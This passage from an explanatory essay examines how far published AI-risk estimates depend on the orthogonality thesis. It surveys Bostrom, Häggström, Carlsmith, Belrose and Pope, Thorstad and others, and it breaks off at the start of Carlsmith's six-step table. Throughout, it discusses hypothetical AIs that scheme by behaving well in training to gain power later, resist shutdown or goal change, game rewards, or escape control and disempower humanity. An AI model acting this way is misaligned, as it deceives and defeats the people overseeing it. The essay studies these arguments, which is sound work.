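# How much published AI risk estimates depend on the orthogonality thesis

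## What the orthogonality thesis says and how an estimate could depend on it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including goals that people would find pointless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in 2012. Writers who fear that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity often start from the thesis because it undercuts the reassuring idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. For the same reason, people who think those fears are overblown often dispute the thesis first.

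*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who considers it effectively zero. Disagreement about the orthogonality thesis could in principle produce a gap that large. Finding out whether it does requires knowing what the thesis claims, which is less than many of its supporters and critics suppose, and how a claim about possible minds could affect a probability estimate.

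### Bostrom's claim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. His thesis is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. The exceptions are minor. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not remain intelligent for long.

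The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom also describes machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi forever. A paperclip maximiser could know more physics than any human and understand that people find its goal absurd, and still use all of that knowledge to make paperclips, perhaps eventually out of the Earth and everyone on it.

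The thesis rests on the idea that an agent can use accurate predictions about the results of its actions to pursue any goal. Bostrom notes the similarity to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rely on Hume. He argues that the thesis would also hold if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override everything else, or if an agent could be highly intelligent without having beliefs that motivate by themselves. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is the only ability the thesis concerns.

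Bostrom answers an objection from moral realism in the same way. Moral realism is the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants or believes. The objection is that a superintelligence might discover these truths and act on them. It would do so only if skill at planning brings an understanding of moral truth, and if whoever understands moral truth is moved to act on it. A realist can deny either condition, so Bostrom can leave open whether moral truths exist.

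The paper's claim is modest. Bostrom writes in a footnote that although most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Elsewhere he suggests that engineers would find it easier to create a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. Someone could reject that forecast about engineering and still accept the thesis.

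### Four readings

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims, and it is possible to hold one without the next.

The weakest version of the thesis, the possibility reading, is that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist. Bostrom's wording commits him only to this. The claim is about the whole range of possible designs, so one design that cannot take every goal does not refute it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to argue that advanced AI could be lethal, gives an example in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of a very general agent, can have goals only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world, but some other design could still have that goal.

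Yudkowsky also defends a stronger version, the no-extra-difficulty reading, which holds that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip. People would work out how to make them, and would still remember to eat and to do useful research along the way. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem, so Yudkowsky thinks it should do at least as well, without needing any peculiar feature in its mind to keep it wanting them. Some goals are still impossible in themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, but making paperclips is easy.

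A paperclip maximiser might keep its goal only because a defect stops it from reflecting on how pointless paperclips are, and the same defect might make it reason worse in general. This agent would satisfy the possibility reading, because it is still intelligent and has that goal, but it would fail the no-extra-difficulty reading, because an agent without the defect would reason better.

The practical reading adds a claim about the AI systems that companies actually build and train, which is that we should not expect them to gain good values merely by becoming more capable. Writers often move from the compatibility claim to this one without saying so. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, begin a paragraph with Bostrom's claim about compatibility and end it with the prediction that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Growiec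 and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the thesis first among at least six reasons why it is hard to make an AI's goals compatible with human flourishing, and they also conclude that we should not expect intelligence itself to make them compatible.

The possibility reading strictly implies only that intelligence does not guarantee good values. Whether intelligence tends to bring good values depends on how people build these systems. If every workable way to reach high capability involved learning from human writing, and that writing passed on ordinary decency along with skill, each gain in capability would in practice bring better values. The practical reading would then be false, even though a paperclip maximiser would be no harder to run than a kind machine and the no-extra-difficulty reading would still be true.

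The strongest claim is the independence reading, which holds that an agent's intelligence gives almost no information about its goals, so that goals are spread over the whole space of possible goals. The name suggests this reading because statisticians call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. The reading also supports counting arguments, which start from the premise that most possible goals are bad for humans and conclude that a given AI's goals probably are too. A chatbot that its developers have trained to be helpful, and that mostly is, fits the practical reading, because its good behaviour came from the training and not from its intelligence. But if companies train nearly all their most capable systems this way, then a system's high capability is evidence about its goals, and the independence reading fails.

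A criticism of the thesis may count against one reading but not another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents the thesis as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory", but rejects it as an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The objection is that an organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values. This is a fair point against the independence of intelligence and values, at least for creatures that evolved, but it does not show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible.

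### From strange goals to danger

A machine with a strange goal isn't necessarily dangerous, since one built to count grains of sand might do only that. The argument for danger also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting one's goals against change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates pi could calculate more digits if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. It would therefore have reason to acquire computers and prevent people from switching it off, even if it had nothing against them.

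Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the claim by supposing that an agent's goals are drawn at random. This represents complete ignorance about the goals and does not commit Tarsney to the independence reading. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. The idea is less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because without knowing its goals one often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. Prediction is easier when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney also discusses two philosophers who are more sceptical. Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but does not think power is among them, and Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical theorems about power-seeking give no strong support to fears of catastrophe.

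Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. This definition includes a paperclip maximiser that someone built by accident, but not a system that faithfully carries out a murderous developer's orders. The difficulty of avoiding misalignment is a separate issue from orthogonality, and Tarsney treats it as a separate premise. Someone can agree that intelligence guarantees nothing about an agent's goals and still think that engineers will instil good ones without much trouble. Tarsney finds it unclear whether this will be hard.

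### Premises and cruxes

In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, published an account of the "double crux". Suppose two people disagree about a claim, A. A second claim, B, is a crux if they also disagree about B and each would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. In CFAR's example, a disagreement over school uniforms depends entirely on whether uniforms blur the distinctions between rich and poor pupils. Disagreements about probabilities need a slightly looser definition, in which a crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that would bring their conclusions much closer if they agreed on it.

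An argument can depend entirely on a premise that does not explain why people disagree about its conclusion. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a bridge's collapse at 1% and another puts it at 60%. Both estimates depend on gravity, since the bridge could not fall without it, but gravity explains none of the 59-point difference. The same may be true of the orthogonality thesis. Philosophers dispute whether the argument for AI risk needs the thesis, but even if it does, the thesis cannot explain why an optimist and a pessimist who both accept it disagree.

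An attack on the orthogonality thesis does not show that the critic's risk estimate depends on it. In a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum about the idea of a "true rejection", the user Pablo explains that critics often raise an objection their view does not depend on, and would keep the view even if someone fully answered the objection. For example, a person may call the thesis naive, lose the argument, and still think the risk is tiny because they expect progress to be slow or engineers to be careful.

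### A test with two numbers

A simple formula helps to tell these cases apart. Let *c* be the probability that capability alone brings values safe for humans before the system is dangerous. Let *m* be the risk of catastrophe if it does not. Then:

risk = (1 − *c*) × *m*

Doubts about the practical reading go into *c*. Nearly everything else that people argue about goes into *m*: whether anyone builds such a system, whether its developers align it through their own efforts, whether it would seek power, and whether it would succeed. Some authors split the risk into more steps, such as six, and multiply the probabilities, but two numbers are enough here.

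If *m* is 50%, someone who sees no chance of capability bringing safe values has a *c* of 0 and a risk estimate of 50%. Someone who gives it a 30% chance, a considerable departure from the practical reading, arrives at 0.7 × 50% = 35%. Both would be very worried despite their philosophical disagreement. Getting the estimate down to 1% through *c* alone requires 1 − *c* to be 0.02. That means a *c* of 0.98, or near certainty that capability brings safe values by itself and in time.

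The risk for a few other combinations:

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 95% | 95% | 66.5% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| *m* = 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| *m* = 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| *m* = 1% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Raising *c* from 0 to 0.5 only halves the risk. A *c* of 0.9 cuts it tenfold, and 0.98 cuts it fiftyfold. Moderate doubts about the thesis therefore cannot lower an estimate from 95% to 1%, a factor of 95, but a strong conviction that it is false could.

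The same published figure can also rest on very different reasoning. Suppose one optimist has a *c* of 0.98 and an *m* of 50%, and another has a *c* of 0.2 and an *m* of 1.25%. Both report a risk of 1%, and both may say in public that they doubt the orthogonality thesis. If both became convinced that capability brings no values at all, *c* would drop to 0, and the first optimist's estimate would rise to 50% while the second's would rise only to 1.25%. Agreeing on the thesis could therefore resolve the first optimist's disagreement with a pessimist at 50%, but it would do little to resolve the second's.

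The effect on an estimate also depends on which reading is in dispute. The possibility reading puts almost no limit on *c*. Even if a paperclip maximiser could exist, *c* could be 0.98, provided the systems people actually build reliably turn out otherwise. The no-extra-difficulty reading removes one reason for a high *c*, the hope that bad goals would make a system less capable. Accepting the practical reading means thinking that *c* is low. The independence reading lowers *c* to about 0 and also raises *m*, because if a system's goals can fall anywhere in the space of possible goals, developers' attempts to steer them have little effect. An argument against independence may therefore lower someone's *m* without convincing them that intelligence makes machines good.

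### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only risk from an AI's own goals. People can also cause great harm with a system that does exactly as they ask. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is a reply to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. It gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and a separate chance of about 8% that people use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A *c* of 1 would reduce the first figure to zero without changing the second. Growiec and Prettner warn that their analysis understates the total risk because it covers AI takeover but not accidents or deliberate misuse.

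A single *c* may also oversimplify value convergence, the tendency, if there is one, of more capable agents to arrive at similar values. Convergence could be partial. For example, a system might come to care that people survive but not that they govern themselves, which would spare them extinction but not a takeover. Convergence could also come too late. A machine that would acquire good values after long reflection may be able to do great harm before then, and only convergence that comes before such harm counts towards *c*.

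The values could also converge on something hostile. On Arbital, Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives significant weight to the possibility that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. The stronger forms of orthogonality would then be false, and the outlook would be worse because *m* would rise while *c* would be no higher. To argue that the risk is lower, a critic therefore has to show that intelligence constrains goals in humanity's favour.

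### Estimates of what, and by when

Insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, but people differ on which outcomes count. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. There is also no standard method for calculating p(doom), according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

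Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), which could include outcomes well short of extinction. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), so the headline figure differs threefold depending on which average is used. Growiec and Prettner say p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century. They distinguish it from the probability of extinction once there is AI that can outperform people at all economically valuable work. Anyone who doubts that such AI will arrive this century should give a higher figure for the second probability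 than for the first.

AI risk estimates can depend heavily on the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. On that question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Presumably nobody's opinion of machine values had changed between the two questions, so most of the gap between the sceptics'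 0.12% on the first and the worried group's 40% on the second reflects the different questions rather than a philosophical disagreement.

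## Whether the argument for AI risk needs the thesis

A risk estimate can depend on the orthogonality thesis only if the argument behind it does. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the usual argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is a version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

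If an uncontrollable AI could have almost any goal, it could have one that is fatal to humans, so there is at least some risk. Putting that risk at 1% or 90% requires a further argument about which goals the AI would probably have.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that they can't be combined, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, as in Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest". In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

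Müller and Cannon then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If it is general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor use of a life. A being that outperforms humans at nearly everything should be able to do the same. If it is instrumental intelligence, they think the danger becomes doubtful instead. A chess program already plays far better than any human, but it is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could win more games with more computers, or with no opponents left alive. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could consider such things would not also ask whether winning matters.

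They illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. On the usual story, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never thinks that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary that the program can have the first two thoughts but not the third.

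The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could consider every thought on the list, but considering a thought does not mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a being less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, is false, and a clever program will see that. If "better" refers to some human moral standard, the program can agree that keeping the promise is better and still have no reason to care.

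The same applies when an AI reflects on its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to make preserving ecosystems its goal instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always worse. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

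An agent could have every skill it needs to escape human control, including a thorough knowledge of ethics, and still keep its original goal. The distinction between reasoning about how to achieve a goal and questioning the goal itself is not arbitrary, because looking beyond the chessboard helps a program win at chess, whereas deciding that chess is pointless does not. This answers the objection that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

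The reply assumes that the AI has a fixed final goal that it uses to judge the alternatives. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that an AI which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it takes for granted that stable final goals are possible. Humans may not have stable final goals. Häggström suggests that our goals change because we are confused about what we want, but an AI that learned its goals from human writing might be confused in the same way. His reply therefore supports the possibility reading, on which a paperclip maximiser that keeps its goal could exist, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone will build one.

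Häggström also returns to the objection from moral realism, which works only if moral truths exist and every sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, the paperclip maximiser would probably give up paperclips. He is sceptical but thinks it deserves a probability above zero, which lowers the risk without eliminating it. He estimates AI-related existential risk over the next 100 years at around 10%. He puts no figure on the Tall Order, but suppose he gave it a 20% chance and thought it would remove all the risk. Ruling it out would then raise his estimate only to 12.5%, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%, so doubts of that size about the thesis hardly affect the result.

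Even the Tall Order might not keep people safe. Häggström cites a passage where Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality required maximising pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) object that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a superintelligence. If humans can combine general intelligence with dangerous goals, it is unclear why AI could not. Müller and Cannon themselves think that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that the risk is worth investigating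 because their own argument may be wrong.

A position between the two sides is also possible. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has defended the orthogonality thesis, suggested to Häggström that one could picture an AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals and ask where they might settle. They could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place under the Tall Order. There might instead be a limited number of places where they could settle, some good for humans and some terrible. Values would then partly converge, and developers would still have to make sure that an AI started out near a good place.

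### From possible to probable

Bostrom and Armstrong both argue that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Armstrong begins his 2013 defence of the thesis by claiming that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal, then argues that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on which goals an agent could have. The second claim might mean that few combinations are impossible, but it could also mean that a superintelligence is about equally likely to have any goal, which is close to the independence reading.

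Armstrong's arguments support only the first meaning. He argues against the view that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He points out that anyone who holds this view must believe some implausible things, such as that nobody could ever build a general-purpose planner and use it for a goal outside that set. But someone could reject all of these beliefs and still expect the goals of superintelligences to be strongly correlated, as human goals are.

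Critics call this ambiguity a "motte and bailey", in which people use the independence reading to conclude that misalignment is nearly certain, then retreat to the possibility reading, which is easier to defend, when someone challenges that conclusion. The more moderate claim that there is a substantial chance AI will be unfriendly may well be true, but it needs evidence about how AI develops, which a proof that unfriendly AI is possible does not provide.

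It is hard to tell how many people have made this mistake. In a poll, one critic asked what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". Some of them may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other, which would be correct. On a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early comment had already called the statistical answer "clearly false" and may have put others off choosing it. Both samples were tiny and self-selected, and their results conflict. The critic guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it.

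Published texts are better evidence that the slide happens. David Denkenberger and colleagues cite Bostrom's paper for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces a similar shift in Yudkowsky's writing. In 2008 Yudkowsky stressed how many minds one could specify in a trillion bits, and concluded that almost any consistent property you can imagine belongs to at least one of them. In 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we consider worthwhile. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The 2008 statement is about which minds are possible, the 2013 statement is about a randomly chosen mind, and the 2025 statement is about the AI that companies will produce.

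### The counting argument

The usual way to get from possibility to probability is a counting argument. According to this argument, most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, so an AI's goals probably are too, unless there is good reason to think that training favours the safe ones.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, applies a version of the argument to "schemers", AIs that behave well during training because this helps them gain power later. Many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an honest AI would need fairly specific goals to do equally well in training. On the strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more possible schemers than honest AIs would do well in training. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version, on which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways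 it could arise.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and use their criticism in a wider case for a low estimate. Their example is a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, a network learned from only 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. By a counting argument, the network should therefore memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice networks learn to add.

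Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to the good one. The huge number of bad possibilities may therefore be very weak evidence of what training will find.

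The result of a counting argument can also depend on what is counted. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a recent forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. Joining two random points on the edge gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line gives 1/4. Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and "random" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a method. Similarly, one could count an AI's possible goals, its possible behaviours or the possible settings of its network,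 and each count could give a different probability of disaster.

Counting goals also presupposes that an AI has a separate part that contains its goal, so that one could swap the goal without changing the AI's intelligence. Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals encourages this picture. Belrose and Pope think that training is unlikely to produce such a part, because engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules. In their view, an AI's goal is only a summary of how it behaves. If they are right, training does not draw one goal from many separate options.

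Defenders of counting can accept that training is not a random draw. In a comment on the forum post, one defender treats the count as a starting point to be revised with evidence about training. The commenter starts with an astronomically small chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly. The chance rises to perhaps 20% after the first stage of training, on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. These numbers are only illustrations, but if training can raise the chance from almost nothing to 50%, the final figure depends almost entirely on what one believes about training.

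A better reply to the comparison with addition is that developers can notice and fix a network that memorises its examples, because it fails when they test it on new ones. A schemer, by definition, does well in training, and it might do well in tests too. The success of ordinary training shows that it favours some kinds of network over others, but not that it favours honest ones. If it favours simple solutions, for instance, it could favour schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal. Belrose and Pope answer that "simple" is ambiguous, and that what researchers know about training points against scheming. By this stage the two sides are arguing about how training works, and no longer about the size of the space of goals.

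Gyges draws a similar conclusion from the way companies build AI. New systems resemble earlier ones and learn from data that humans produced, so developers explore new designs by starting from existing ones. Gyges still thinks that careless developers could cause a catastrophe, and that a system trained on nothing about human values would probably acquire few of them. The argument counts against near-certain doom but is compatible with considerable risk.

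### Where philosophers see the weak link

Bales and colleagues discuss the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as two claims behind the fear that AI will seek power. Of the two, only instrumental convergence explains why an AI would seek power. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason to expect AI to be safe, but it does not show that AI is dangerous.

Part of that case comes from two known faults in training. In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. Developers rewarded one system for points in a boat race it was supposed to win, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. A system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields for protection, and it kept collecting shields where there were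 no monsters. Although neither system endangered anyone, both examples suggest that a goal can go wrong even when developers are trying to get it right. Neither involves a random draw from the space of goals.

Bales and colleagues also report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that applies to both claims. He argues that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true of most possible goals but irrelevant to the goals of those systems. Bales and colleagues add that both claims assume AI systems will have goals at all. Carlsmith expects they will, because systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated tasks. Eric Drexler, another researcher, thinks developers could and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

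Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the appeal to instrumental convergence and does not dispute the orthogonality thesis. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power, and that they would probably pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for AI risk need the third claim, and Thorstad thinks that most of them establish only the first. His example is that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

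Misalignment alone does not close this gap, because it comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that cares about something else so much that it outweighs everything. Thorstad doubts that the known faults in training would produce errors that large in advanced systems. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations.

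As part of his evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which shows that it understood the moral objection, but a paperclip maximiser could understand it too. We can't tell from a conversation what a more powerful system would do when it acts. Thorstad's optimism depends partly on the idea that more capable systems will learn better values, given reasonable training data. Although his criticism is directed at instrumental convergence, it relies on partial doubt about the practical reading of the thesis.

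He also examines attempts to prove mathematically that AI will seek power, the best known of which is by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room contains several states, while shutdown is a single state with no way out. Most ways of distributing a set of rewards among the states put the highest reward in one of the rooms, so in most cases the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping more options open is optimal for most arrangements of rewards.

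This is a counting argument in mathematical form, and Thorstad objects to it on similar grounds. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Developers could then remove the danger just by telling AIs about Dreamland. If the reply is that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

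Thorstad also applies the method to himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad ways to rearrange his values, but it does not make him any more dangerous.

Critics of the claim that AIs will seek power sometimes count possible goals too. Gallow finds that power is not a convergent means by assuming that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Bales and colleagues note that this opens the finding to the same complaint, and they advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that AI systems are likely to have.

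### A proof without random goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a mathematical argument in which the developer does try to convey the right goal. The developer's preferences are too complicated to write down, so the AI receives an approximation of them. The AI knows its environment well and does whatever scores best on the approximation. The argument concerns how much information about the developer's preferences the approximation must contain for the result to be safe.

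In their simplest case every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *s* be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, *v* the required probability that the AI produces a safe one, and *a* the probability that any particular outcome is attainable. The minimum amount of information is then:

bits ≥ (1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*a* is there because the developer does not know which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about, and so has to identify many safe ones as backups.

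Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the AI must produce a safe one at least half the time, and one outcome in a million is attainable. The expression in square brackets comes to about 2.33, so the developer must convey at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is very little. For an AI that maintains a company's software, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome, and that the developer might need to specify millions or billions of them. The alarming conclusion depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare and each outcome being very hard to attain.

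It also depends on how human preferences work. The main theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about whether any other is, however similar. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are probably more regular, since someone who learns that people object to poisoned water can guess that they also object to poisoned air.

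The proof assumes that the AI's objective is fixed and concerns only outcomes, not how the AI brings them about. Greater capability therefore never improves the objective, so the proof assumes the practical reading of the thesis. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that companies usually stop training early and deploy a system that no longer learns, and that this system is not explicitly maximising such an objective. They also suggest that developers could limit an AI's capabilities or keep updating its objective as they learn more. The result is a warning about one way of building powerful AI, without an estimate of how likely anyone is to build it that way.

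### Which reading each argument needs

The arguments call for different versions of the thesis, and each also needs a premise that the thesis does not provide.

| Argument | Reading it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could have a fatal goal, so there is some risk | Possibility | AI that escapes human control |
| Most possible goals are bad, so an AI's goals probably are | Independence | A justified way of counting goals |
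| Faults in training will give AI dangerous goals | Practical | Evidence that the faults will be large and will persist in capable systems |
| AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity | Practical | A strong form of instrumental convergence |
| A very capable AI with an imperfect fixed objective will cause a catastrophe | Practical | An AI that really maximises such an objective, and safe outcomes that are very hard to specify |

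Even the first argument needs less than Bostrom's full claim. If a superintelligence could have only ten possible goals, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but there would still be a risk if one of those goals was to turn the Earth into computers. None of the arguments strictly requires the no-extra-difficulty reading either. That reading matters mainly to whether a misaligned AI would win a conflict, since an AI that reasoned badly because of its strange goal would be easier to stop.

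Only the counting argument requires the independence reading. Refuting that reading is a good reply to people who think doom is nearly certain because the space of goals is so large. It does not affect the argument from faults in training. How much risk that argument supports depends on how often those faults occur, how serious they are and whether developers catch them in time.

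## Where the thesis enters estimates built step by step

Some authors estimate the risk by splitting the argument into steps, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the probabilities. These estimates show how much the author doubts each step, so we can find the step that depends on the orthogonality thesis and calculate how much the total would change if the author changed their mind about the thesis.

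The main example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Twelve reviewers and a group of professional forecasters later gave their own probabilities for his steps, so when people disagree about the total, we can compare their estimates for each step.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. The program AlphaGo makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

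All six steps have to happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the steps above it are true:

| Step | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
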